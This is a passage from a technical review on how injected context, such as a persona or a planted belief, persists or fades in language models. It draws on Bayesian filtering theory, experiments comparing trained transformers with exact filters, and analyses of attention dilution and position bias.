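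The curve $a\,r^k+c$ fits neither gap column. The gap grows at first because contrary evidence moves the undecided clean run much more than the nearly certain injected run. With a fixed persona, the gap stays close to 1 for a long time, then falls from 0.99 at turn 31 to 0.01 at turn 49. An experimenter who stopped at turn 20 would report lock-in, even though the filter was accumulating contrary evidence at a steady rate.

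### Five predictions

A model that behaves like this filter should show the following.

1. Neutral text makes an injection fade only if the model treats the matter as changeable. A mood or a persona should weaken over fifty turns of small talk, and the user's place of birth should not. The kind of change matters too. If a persona can end but never resume, the gap shrinks by 0.99 per turn instead of 0.98, its half-life is 69 turns, and both runs end up certain that the persona has ended.

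2. Contrary evidence speeds the fading. With e = 0.01, twenty neutral turns reduce a gap of 0.50 to 0.33, while twenty turns with 0.5 units of contrary evidence reduce it to 0.002. Supporting evidence also closes the gap, because the clean run catches up. If the persona is fixed and every reply favours the joker by 0.5 units, the clean run reaches a probability of 0.98 by turn 8. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that a model is abandoning the injected belief, and an experimenter has to record both runs' probabilities.

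3. A fixed matter that never comes up again does not fade. It makes up the residual floor, and an injection that mentions a tone of voice and a date of birth could lose one and keep the other. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles this case. In a task with a running counter, the experimenters altered one line of the model's own output, around step 100, so that its counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the error was still there at step 200. When every later message began with the correct value, the model returned to it within one or two steps. The task told the model to carry the previous value forward, however, and each new line repeated the wrong number, so the error may have survived through copying.

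4. Large injections saturate. Against 0.5 units of contrary evidence per turn, injections of 5, 20 and 100 units hold out for 10, 40 and 200 turns if the persona is fixed. With e = 0.01, they pass even odds on turns 7, 8 and 8. A longer description of the persona then adds almost nothing, but an instruction never to break character might, if it lowers e. At e = 0.0001 the ceiling is 9.2, and a 20-unit injection lasts until turn 17.

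5. Reading the injection again restarts the clock. If someone restates the 20-unit injection after turn 8, the log-odds return to almost 20 and take another eight turns to pass even odds. The restatement has to count as news, for instance that the persona still applies. A verbatim copy of a statement about a fixed matter tells a Bayesian reasoner nothing new.

An experiment by Dongre and colleagues partly tests the fifth prediction. In simulated retail and airline conversations, they restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence from the reference model usually dropped at once, and in some cases it rose again later. Averaged over all turns, it was 6 to 12 percent lower than without reminders. They interpret this as a lower resting level, whereas the filter predicts temporary dips, and two reminders in a short conversation are too few to show which is right. Their estimates of the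 resting level are also mixed, since in a separate rewriting task the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

### Where a chat can depart from the filter

The predictions assume that later text does not depend on the belief, that the update follows Bayes' rule, and that the text comes from the process the filter assumes. A chat can violate each assumption.

Unlike the observer in a hidden Markov model, a language model writes about half of the conversation it reads. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can mistake its own choices for evidence, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks each box with probability one half.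 If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o what the box contains. The correct update multiplies the prior probability of each location by the probability of finding o if the prize is there and the model chooses a. The mistaken update also multiplies by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a given θ. The correct update omits this factor because it treats the choice as the model's own intervention, so the model learns only from the choice's effects. The two updates agree if the model can see θ, so a persona spelled out in the system prompt leaves little room for this error. If the choice comes causally before θ, it determines θ. For example,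 a model that agrees to call itself Sam makes it true that its name in this chat is Sam. But if it guesses that a user is a beginner and writes a simple explanation, that explanation is not evidence that the user is a beginner.

A short calculation shows what happens when a filter treats its own replies as evidence about the persona. If it gives the joker a probability of p and the software samples the reply from its forecast, a joke comes with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). Afterwards the belief is 0.6p divided by that number. If there is no joke, the belief is 0.4p divided by the probability of no joke. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

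$$0.6\,p+0.4\,p=p .$$

On average, then, the filter's own reply does not change its belief. If the persona can switch, the average gap between the runs is multiplied by 0.98 each turn, just as with neutral text, however revealing the replies are. With a fixed persona, each run becomes more and more certain of one persona or the other, but the average gap stays at 0.40, because runs that start at 0.90 end with the joker 90 percent of the time and runs that start at 0.50 do so half of the time. If both filters instead received replies from a formal writer, they would both settle on the formal persona and the gap would vanish. The stability theorems do not cover self-written replies because the two runs no longer receive the same observations.

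Two features of real chats complicate this result. User messages supply outside evidence, though users also react to what the model has written. And the balance no longer holds if software always picks the most probable reply. With a filter at 0.90, the software would then pick a joke every time. With a filter at 0.70, it would never pick one, because the forecast probability of a joke is only 45 percent. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) describes a related difficulty in decision problems with a hidden Markov state. Once a learner's actions determine which rewards it observes, the probabilities of the hidden state given all its data depend on its strategy, and generally differ from those of a filter that uses only the contexts.

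A model can also depart from Bayes' rule. It rereads the injection before every reply, while a filter counts it once. If each rereading acted as 0.6 units of fresh evidence for the joker, against 0.5 units from the replies, then with e = 0.01 the belief in the joker would settle at 0.91. Double counting alone would cause this lock-in. The opposite error is to lose information that is still valid. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) studies a common type of transformer and assumes that certain internal values stay away from zero. Xiang proves that a prompt's effect on the next token then eventually vanishes for any fixed text that follows the prompt. This contradicts the third prediction, because even a fixed matter that nobody mentions again would eventually fade. However, the bound is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured, so it leaves open whether the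 fading matters in practice.

Finally, the assumed process may be wrong. The simplest error is a wrong value of e, which *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) also analyses. The consequences can be mild, since the ceiling depends only on the logarithm of e. Lowering e from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the crossing only from turn 8 to turn 17. Glaze and colleagues used people's choices to infer the value of e they assumed in a task where the source of the data switched at various rates. The inferred and true rates correlated at 0.72, so people adapted, but imperfectly. The same method would work on a language model's answers.

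Assuming a single switching rate would be a more serious error. According to *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), the amount that earlier text helps predict later text falls as a power of the distance between them, and at every distance examined, most earlier sentences still helped. A two-persona process with one value of e gives geometric decay instead. Many hidden features that change at different rates could together produce a power law, since the slow features dominate once the effects of the fast ones have faded. The influence of context on a model that predicts human text well would then have no single half-life, even if the model followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

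### Forced and free continuations

An experimenter can append the same text to both prompts (a *forced* continuation) or let the model write its own replies in each run (a *free* continuation). Comparing the two shows how much of the injected context's influence depends on the model's own text.

A more complete version crosses the two factors. Let both runs generate freely and save the transcripts. Then ask the same question after each transcript, once with the injection in place and once without it. Write P(I, T) for the probability of the answer that the injection favours, where I says whether the injection is present and T which run wrote the transcript. The total effect splits into

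$$\underbrace{P(\text{inj},T_{\text{inj}})-P(\text{clean},T_{\text{inj}})}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{P(\text{clean},T_{\text{inj}})-P(\text{clean},T_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{carried by the replies}} .$$

With invented values of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.30 for the three probabilities, the total effect is 0.50, of which 0.08 is direct and 0.42 comes through the replies. Deleting the injection would then change little, because the model's earlier replies would still be in its context.

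Xiang measured the direct part with forced continuations, in which the same human-written passage followed two different prompts. The prompts differed in one word, in phrasing or in language, or had nothing in common. Xiang compared the model's internal states, and the difference between these need not match the difference between its answers. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference between states fell roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after t tokens, with α between 0.55 and 0.7, so each halving took about three times as many tokens as the one before. With forced text, a difference in the prompts' language faded about as fast as a one-word change. When the models wrote freely, the prompt's language remained recognisable from the output. That fits the idea that the replies carry the language forward, but Xiang's theorem does not prove this. The theorem bounds the direct effect at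 each step, and the sum of these bounds grows without limit, so small direct effects could still accumulate.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, compared both kinds of history in a realistic dialogue. Nine models played the controller for a recorded flight with 36 exchanges, under five system prompts that ranged from a bare role description to an overloaded list of rules. The history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. The main score measured how far each reply shared the real controller's words in the same order. With a worked example from another flight in the prompt, the results were:

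| System prompt | History of own replies | History of real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Heaviest | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The heaviest prompt thus lowered the score by 0.085 when the history contained the models' own replies and by 0.020 when it contained the real ones, which suggests that about three quarters of the damage came through the replies. In the transcripts, a model answers "Roger" where it should give an instruction, and with that answer in its history it becomes more likely to answer "Roger" again. On a second score, for similarity of meaning, the real history removed only about half of the damage, so the share that came through the replies depends on the measure.

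The real replies were not neutral either, because they contained wind speeds and altimeter settings. Models that had read them began to add such figures unprompted, with invented values, and the rating for avoiding invented content fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. A forced continuation carries evidence of its own, so an experimenter who wants to measure fading on neutral text has to check that the text is neutral.

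In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and varied the share of wrong totals in the forced history. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so the drop came from the errors rather than the length of the context. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those totals. Models therefore differ in whether they treat their own past output as evidence.

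*Beyond the Opening* (2026) combines the two kinds of continuation. The experimenters replace the first token of a model's reasoning, for example "Okay" with "To", keep the next 50 to 200 tokens unchanged and then let the model continue freely. If the length of the remaining reasoning differs systematically, the first token's effect must have persisted through the unchanged tokens. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures persona drift in 23 models by replaying a transcript that the models did not write, so it does not test drift caused by a model's own replies.

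The comparison between forced and free runs isolates the assumption that later text is independent of the belief. Testing the other two assumptions requires several forced continuations. In the two-persona filter, one number, e, controls both the fading on neutral text and the ceiling on old evidence. If a gap shrinks by 2 percent per turn over neutral text, then e is 0.01, the ceiling must be 4.6, and a 20-unit injection must pass even odds on the eighth turn against 0.5 units of contrary evidence per turn. An experimenter can therefore estimate e from the neutral run and check the contrary run against it without adjusting any other parameter. A mismatch shows that the update or the assumed process is wrong, but doesn't show which one. The experimenter has to specify the process before looking at the results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any curve look Bayesian.

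## Do trained transformers compute the beliefs of a Bayesian filter?

Nobody knows the true process that generates a real conversation, so any test on a chatbot has to assume one. Researchers can avoid this by generating sequences from a hidden Markov model they choose, training a small network on them and comparing the network with the exact filter. Most of these networks are *transformers*, the design behind most language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier ones.

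There is good reason to expect a trained transformer to match a Bayesian filter. Training penalises a language model by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives every token its true probability given the text so far. If a hidden state produces the text, this probability is a Bayesian filter's forecast.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept θ, which selects one hidden Markov model out of many. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", where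 the concept is a person's nationality. An ideal predictor averages over concepts:

$$p(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(y\mid\text{prompt},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Further examples concentrate the last factor on the right concept. In filter stability terms, θ is a fixed hidden state, so only contrary evidence can reduce the influence of a prompt that suggests the wrong concept. This describes an ideal predictor, and experiments must test whether training produces one.

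### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for a filter's belief inside a trained network. Their main example has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its typical token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

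An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees an A assigns the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, while a B in its place changes the three to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own fixed rule, and each rule maps the set of reachable beliefs onto a distorted copy inside that set, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

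The transformer had four layers and a context of ten tokens, and it saw only the tokens, never the hidden states. Shai and colleagues recorded its *activations*, here the 64 numbers that the last layer computes at each position, and calculated the exact belief for the same input. They then looked for a single matrix W and vector c that turn the activations a into the belief b for all inputs:

$$b\approx Wa+c .$$

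The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted W and c on 20 percent of the inputs and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fit doesn't produce a fractal from any activations whatsoever.

In this example the forecast of the next token determines the belief, so the network might have stored only its forecast. Results from a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, rule this out. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances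 between forecasts (R² = 0.31). For this process, the linear map needed the activations of all layers together. Beliefs that give the same forecast for the next token can give different forecasts for later ones, so a network that discarded the difference would eventually predict worse.

Training does not reward a network for learning a distinction that never affects any forecast. Kaijser's ring, started from its long-run distribution, produces a sequence of fair coin tosses. Representing the ring would not improve a transformer's predictions of that sequence, so this kind of persistence is unlikely to arise from training on prediction.

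The experiment shows the belief is present in the activations, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes it by Bayesian updating. The experiment also reveals little about slow forgetting, because with these transition probabilities the difference between two starting beliefs shrinks by 15 percent per token even without evidence, and no context was longer than ten tokens.

### Matching the exact filter

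In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared a transformer's output with the exact filter's at each step. They generated every sequence from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, so memorising particular models did not help. They drew each model's tables A and H at random and encoded them at the start of the input. The transformer had 2.68 million parameters and trained on sequences of 20 observations.

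They measured error as the average absolute difference between the entropy of each forecast and that of the exact filter's forecast. Entropy is a forecast's uncertainty in bits, and it can't exceed 2.32 for five symbols. They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers, and a plain feedforward network (MLP) of similar size.

| Observations | Full transformer | No attention in top two layers | MLP |
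|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 | not given |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 | 0.40 |

At the training length, the full transformer's error is negligible. It is about 170 times larger at 1.5 times that length and almost 400 times larger at 2.5 times, though it is still only about 1 percent of the maximum entropy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the error grows smoothly, without a jump after step 20, and conclude that the network learned a general updating rule. The version without late attention also looks accurate at 20 observations, but by 50 it almost completely fails to match the filter, so accuracy at the training length is poor evidence of accuracy on longer sequences.

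Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions at the training length. They report an average total variation distance of 0.018. Their reported Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats is inconsistent with that figure, because by Pinsker's inequality it would limit the average distance to 0.0074. They also don't make clear whether the network learned to predict symbols, as a language model does, or the hidden states.

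Random tables of this kind usually mix within a few steps, so the filter's initial belief soon has little effect and the task rarely requires long memory. A network could do well using only recent observations. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* that a window of recent observations is enough to approximate the filter whenever the distance between two forecasts is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs behind them, which is a strong form of observability. They also construct a transformer that uses such a window.

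The window in the proof grows as γ⁻⁴. If the two personas' joke rates are 12 and 10 percent instead of 60 and 10, γ falls from 0.5 to 0.02, and the guaranteed window becomes about 390,000 times longer. A shorter window may be enough in practice, but a network with a fixed window can lose evidence that a filter would still use.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four types of network on three tasks. In the first, the network eliminates fixed hypotheses one by one. The second is the hidden Markov model, and in the third the network must recall which item it saw paired with a given cue. Two of the networks, Mamba and the LSTM, are recurrent, which means they carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

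| Network | Fixed hypotheses (error in bits) | Hidden Markov model (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

The LSTM accumulated evidence about a fixed quantity roughly as well as the transformer and Mamba did, but it failed when the hidden state could change. A network can therefore learn one of the two mechanisms of forgetting without the other. The ranking of the three architectures is less certain, because details of the set-up matter a great deal. The transformer in this comparison had about as many parameters as the one in the length test, but its error was about 650 times larger.

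### Good predictions from wrong updates

Even a close match between a network's probabilities and the exact filter's leaves room for wrong updates. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?*, prove this for a hidden Markov model with noisy numerical observations. They compare the exact filter with a substitute that handles possible switches differently. For two states with switching probability e, let L be the old log-odds and C = ln((1 − e)/e) the ceiling on old evidence. The substitute replaces the exact discount with

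$$C\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-2e)L}{C}\right).$$

The two rules treat weak beliefs almost alike and have the same ceiling, but they differ in between. Suppose the old log-odds equal C. With e = 0.01, the exact rule reduces them to 3.9 and the substitute to 3.5. With e = 0.0001 the results are 8.5 and 7.0, and with e = 10⁻⁸ they are 17.7 and 14.0. As e shrinks, the difference in log-odds grows, but the difference in probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0007 and then to less than one in a million. When both filters are almost certain of the same state, even a large difference in log-odds hardly changes the probabilities.

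Wen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of states, the largest difference between the two rules grows without limit as switches become rarer, while the probabilities at that point converge. They also prove that the two filters' probabilities converge on average when both process the same observations for a number of steps proportional to ln(1/e). A switch is very unlikely over so few steps, so neither filter usually needs to reverse an earlier belief.

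The difference in log-odds matters once the evidence turns. Against 0.5 units of contrary evidence per reply, log-odds of 8.5 hold out for about 17 replies and log-odds of 7.0 for about 14, although the two forecasts were almost identical beforehand. The discrepancy can be much larger in a filter without a ceiling. Wen and colleagues ran four simplified filters with e = 1/256 and measured how far their predictions of the hidden state were from the exact filter's, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats:

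| Filter | After 7 observations | After 2,048 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ceiling (the substitute above) | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| Hard ceiling | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| Constant discount, no ceiling | 0.079 | 5.53 |
| No discount | 0.084 | 14.54 |

Each observation supplies 2 units of evidence on average. In a long stretch without a switch, the constant-discount filter approaches log-odds of 256, while the exact filter stays near its ceiling of 5.5. After a switch, the exact filter needs about three observations to return to even odds, and the constant-discount filter needs up to 88. In a similar run, the filter without a ceiling favoured the wrong state about 18 percent of the time. An experimenter who looked only at the first seven observations would see a small error and miss the slow recovery.

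Good average predictions are weak evidence of correct forgetting unless the test includes enough cases where an established belief has to reverse. A better test gives the model a long run of evidence for one state, then evidence for another, and counts the steps until its answer changes.

These four filters are hand-written formulas, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that trained networks resemble them. They also trained networks on sequences of at most eight observations and tested them on sequences of up to 2,048, counting a network as successful if it closed at least half of the gap between a weak baseline and the smooth-ceiling filter. A GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, succeeded for four of six switching probabilities, Mamba with two blocks for two, and Mamba with one block for none. Recurrent networks like the LSTM can thus learn to filter a changing state, at least when the process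 is always the same and they don't have to read its tables from the input.

### Dropping evidence after a change

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested forgetting after a switch, using transformers trained for it. Each input was a list of 30 number problems. One linear rule produced the answers up to some point, and an unrelated rule produced the rest. The model had to predict each answer from the problems and answers so far.

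The best strategy, *Bayesian model averaging*, considers every possible change point k. For each one it fits a rule to the data after k alone, and it weights the resulting predictions by how well each k explains the data. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this to any desired accuracy. In their construction, the first layer computes running totals of the quantities that the fit requires. The next layer looks up the total at each candidate k and subtracts it from the current one, which leaves only the contribution of the data after k:

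$$A_k(t)=P_{t-1}-P_k .$$

Later layers fit the rules and average the predictions. The old data stay in the context, and the subtraction removes their influence.

The number of layers is constant for a given accuracy, but the construction needs one *attention head* for each candidate change point, where a head is a unit that looks up earlier positions. One head is enough if the input marks the change point, but the number of heads grows with the length of the sequence if the change could have happened anywhere. The proof covers a single change between two linear rules, and it shows that suitable parameters exist without showing that training finds them.

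Experiments suggest that trained transformers can compute the beliefs of a Bayesian filter in small cases. Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on sequences whose rule changed between positions 10 and 20, then tested them on a change at position 12. Without a marker for the change, the models' errors rose to almost ten times the normal level, and they needed several more observations to discount the old rule. Bayesian model averaging gave closely matching results, so the delay came from the lack of a signal that the rule had changed. Models that received a marker just after the change recovered as soon as it arrived.

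When the new rule was roughly the negative of the old one, models given the change point used the old data to predict the new answers, as an ideal Bayesian would. They had therefore learned to do more than ignore old text. But the markers in these experiments were always accurate, and every training sequence contained exactly one change. In a chat, an instruction to start afresh isn't guaranteed to mark a real change, so discarding everything before it is less justified.

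*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses a simplified form of attention that gradually forgets earlier examples by multiplying their weight by a factor λ at each step. When the rule behind the examples drifted over time, this version had lower training and test errors than one without the factor. The analysis uses the same λ for everything in the context, whereas a Bayesian filter can forget a persona while keeping a date of birth.

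### From toy models to large language models

Large language models can also track a hidden state that first appears in their context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six open models of up to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. A linear map from the activations predicted the exact belief with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that the map reads, the models' predictions stayed about as good if the new values fitted the right belief, but became much worse if they fitted an unrelated one. The models therefore use this information, which Shai and colleagues had left as an open question.

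The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, and even then Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only as well as an ideal forecaster that sees just the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, the activations contained more useful information than the output reflected. Balcells and colleagues had also chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results do not show how often a large model tracks a hidden state. The slow start may also make persistence harder to measure. While a model is still inferring the process, it is also inferring how quickly the state changes, so its rate of forgetting may differ between the beginning and the end of a context.

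*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A teacher model wrote short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, at random, the direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear map from the transformer's activations identified the current direction correctly 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an optimal observer who knew the teacher and the switching rule.

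The R² for the whole belief was 0.49. A second network never learned the ring, because in its training text the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It still reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the tracking came from accumulating evidence, and knowing the transitions added a little. Before the first switch in a document, when knowing the transitions doesn't help, the two networks did equally well.

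Evidence from models trained on natural text without a planted state is weaker still. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. Such shapes can arise without representing a belief, so Levinson tested whether a point's position within the shape carried predictive information beyond any single feature. Position had a clear advantage for points near the corners in three candidates and for points in the interior in four. Levinson regards these results as preliminary.

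These findings make it reasonable to treat a large model as an approximate filter for some hidden states, but the accuracy of the toy models does not carry over. Shai and colleagues note that an exact belief about everything that shapes natural language would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a model must compress it, and nobody knows what the compression discards. Their toy processes were also ergodic, whereas different users resemble separate processes that never turn into one another, so a filter can forget its belief about the user only through new evidence. Chat models are also trained further on instructions and human ratings, and the argument from next-token prediction does not apply to that training. How fast they forget therefore has to be measured in the chat models themselves, for example by how far each new piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of their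 answers.

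## How do attention and recurrent architectures keep or lose early text?

An injected context can affect an answer only if the network carries information from it to the position where it computes the next token. Transformers keep a separate record of every earlier token and read from these records at each step, so early text competes for attention with a growing amount of later text. Recurrent networks compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory, and each update can weaken or blur the information from early text.

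### Attention step by step

A transformer stores a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. In every layer, an *attention head* computes three more vectors from each of these: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head scores every position j up to t by how well the query at t matches the key at j, and then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$s_{tj}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(s_{ti})}.$$

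Here d is the number of entries in a query. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the vector that position t already had, a step called the *residual connection*. The *causal mask* restricts each position to reading from itself and earlier positions. A typical model has many heads in each layer and dozens of layers, so later layers read from vectors that already mix information from many tokens.

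### Dilution

Because the weights sum to one, every added token takes some weight from the others. If all scores are equal, an injected context of n tokens in a total of N gets n/N of the weight, so 500 tokens out of 100,000 get 0.5 percent. If its scores are higher than the rest by an advantage a, its share is

$$\frac{n\,\exp(a)}{n\,\exp(a)+N-n}.$$

The share reaches one half when a = ln((N − n)/n), which is ln 199, or about 5.3, in this example. For the same 500 tokens at other lengths:

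| Context length | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 5.3 | Advantage needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 91% | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 9% | 7.6 |

With any fixed advantage, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, so it halves whenever the context doubles and has no fixed half-life. In Xiang's measurements, the difference between two prompts also faded as a power of the number of later tokens, but more slowly.

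Trained attention heads can produce advantages this large. If queries and keys have 64 entries, each 1 or −1, a perfect match scores 64/8 = 8, while unrelated pairs typically score within about 1 of 0. The advantage a matching token needs to receive half the attention weight grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so a good match can still receive substantial weight even among a million tokens of unrelated text.

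Later text that matches equally well draws more attention away from early text than unrelated text does. If 1,000 later tokens also have the advantage of 5.3, the early 500 tokens' share of attention in a 100,000-token context drops from 50 to 25 percent. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes dilution as the case where many tokens have similar scores and each one's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of effective competitors. An early instruction should therefore lose more attention to a long discussion of similar instructions than to an equally long recipe.

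Attention weight is also an imperfect measure of influence. Many models put a lot of weight on the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, a pattern called an *attention sink*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares several small models and finds that ranking them by sink weight does not predict which parts of the context each one recalls best. An attention head with only 0.5 percent of its weight on a prompt can still change the answer if later layers amplify the information it takes from the prompt.

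Whether a transformer forgets early text therefore depends on more than dilution. A question about a user's date of birth can produce a query that matches the sentence stating the date. A request for a joking tone is harder to retrieve because later messages may never mention tone, so the network must have learned to look up the request without a cue. This is one reason researchers also measure attention to system prompts directly.

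### Why the first and last tokens have an advantage

Even with equal scores in every layer, stacking layers favours the start of the context. Take three tokens. In the first layer, position 3 reads one third from each. In the second layer it again reads one third from each position, but position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is an equal mix of tokens 1 and 2, and position 3 is a mix of all three. The total share of token 1 is therefore

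$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)\approx 0.61,$$

compared with 0.28 for token 2 and 0.11 for token 3. After ten layers, token 1 has 99.8 percent. Early tokens gain because they reach the last position both directly and through every position in between.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token's share of influence approaches one as layers are added, even when attention scores are unequal. This holds for any text, provided the matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay within fixed bounds. The exponential in the attention formula never gives a position exactly zero weight, so the first token can always influence later positions. Their proof leaves out residual connections, and the first token's share does not approach one in real models with dozens of layers.

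Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, first posted in March 2026, adds the residual connections and obtains an exact formula. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Let H be the number of layers and α the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, with 1 − α coming through the residual connection. The influence of position x on the last position has the density

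$$\rho(x)=(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom Hr\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\bigl(\ln\frac1x\bigr)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first term is a spike at the last token. The rest is easier to understand as a random walk that begins at the last token and moves back through the layers. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability 1 − α and otherwise jumps to a random position between the start of the sequence and its current position. Here r is the number of jumps, and ρ describes where the walk ends. Each jump halves the position on average, so a few jumps bring the walk close to the start of the sequence.

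For a context of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives the following shares of influence. The value α = 0.1 is invented.

| Network | First 500 tokens | Middle 500 tokens | Last 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no residual connection | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 6 layers, no residual connection | 56% | under 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 24 layers, α = 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% | 8% |

Six layers are enough to raise a 500-token prompt's share from 0.5 percent to a majority, even if the network has learned nothing about the prompt. In the bottom row, the final token accounts for almost all of the 8 percent at the end. The 499 tokens before it share about 0.1 percent, less than the block in the middle. The formula therefore explains why the opening has an advantage, but not why models often use the last few thousand tokens well.

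The formula assumes an untrained network with random weights, in which queries and keys are unrelated and attention is uniform on average. It also assumes the same α in every layer and a very long context, and it ignores the parts of each layer that process positions separately. "Influence" means how strongly a small change in a token's input vector changes the final position's vector. Chowdhury does not claim that this measures retrieval accuracy.

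Within those limits, the formula works well. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured influence. Training kept the U-shape, with the least influence in the middle, at least in this one small model. But the ratio between the highest and lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000, and the peak at the end spread over the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, the trained model also showed sharp peaks where one excerpt ended and the next began.

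Trained models also use positional encodings, which give attention information about the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to this distance from each attention score. A penalty of 0.001 per token cancels a score advantage of 5.3 after 5,300 tokens. RoPE, which is more common, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that scores depend on distance. According to Wu and colleagues, both methods weaken the influence of distant tokens within a layer, but stacking layers shifts influence back towards the start of the sequence. The balance between these two effects depends on the model.

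Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine all of these effects in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They prove that, under mild conditions on the attention pattern, extra layers shift influence towards the start of the text, while stronger residual connections and distance penalties shift it towards the end. They also measure how much each layer of a real model relies on attention, whereas Chowdhury assumes a constant value.

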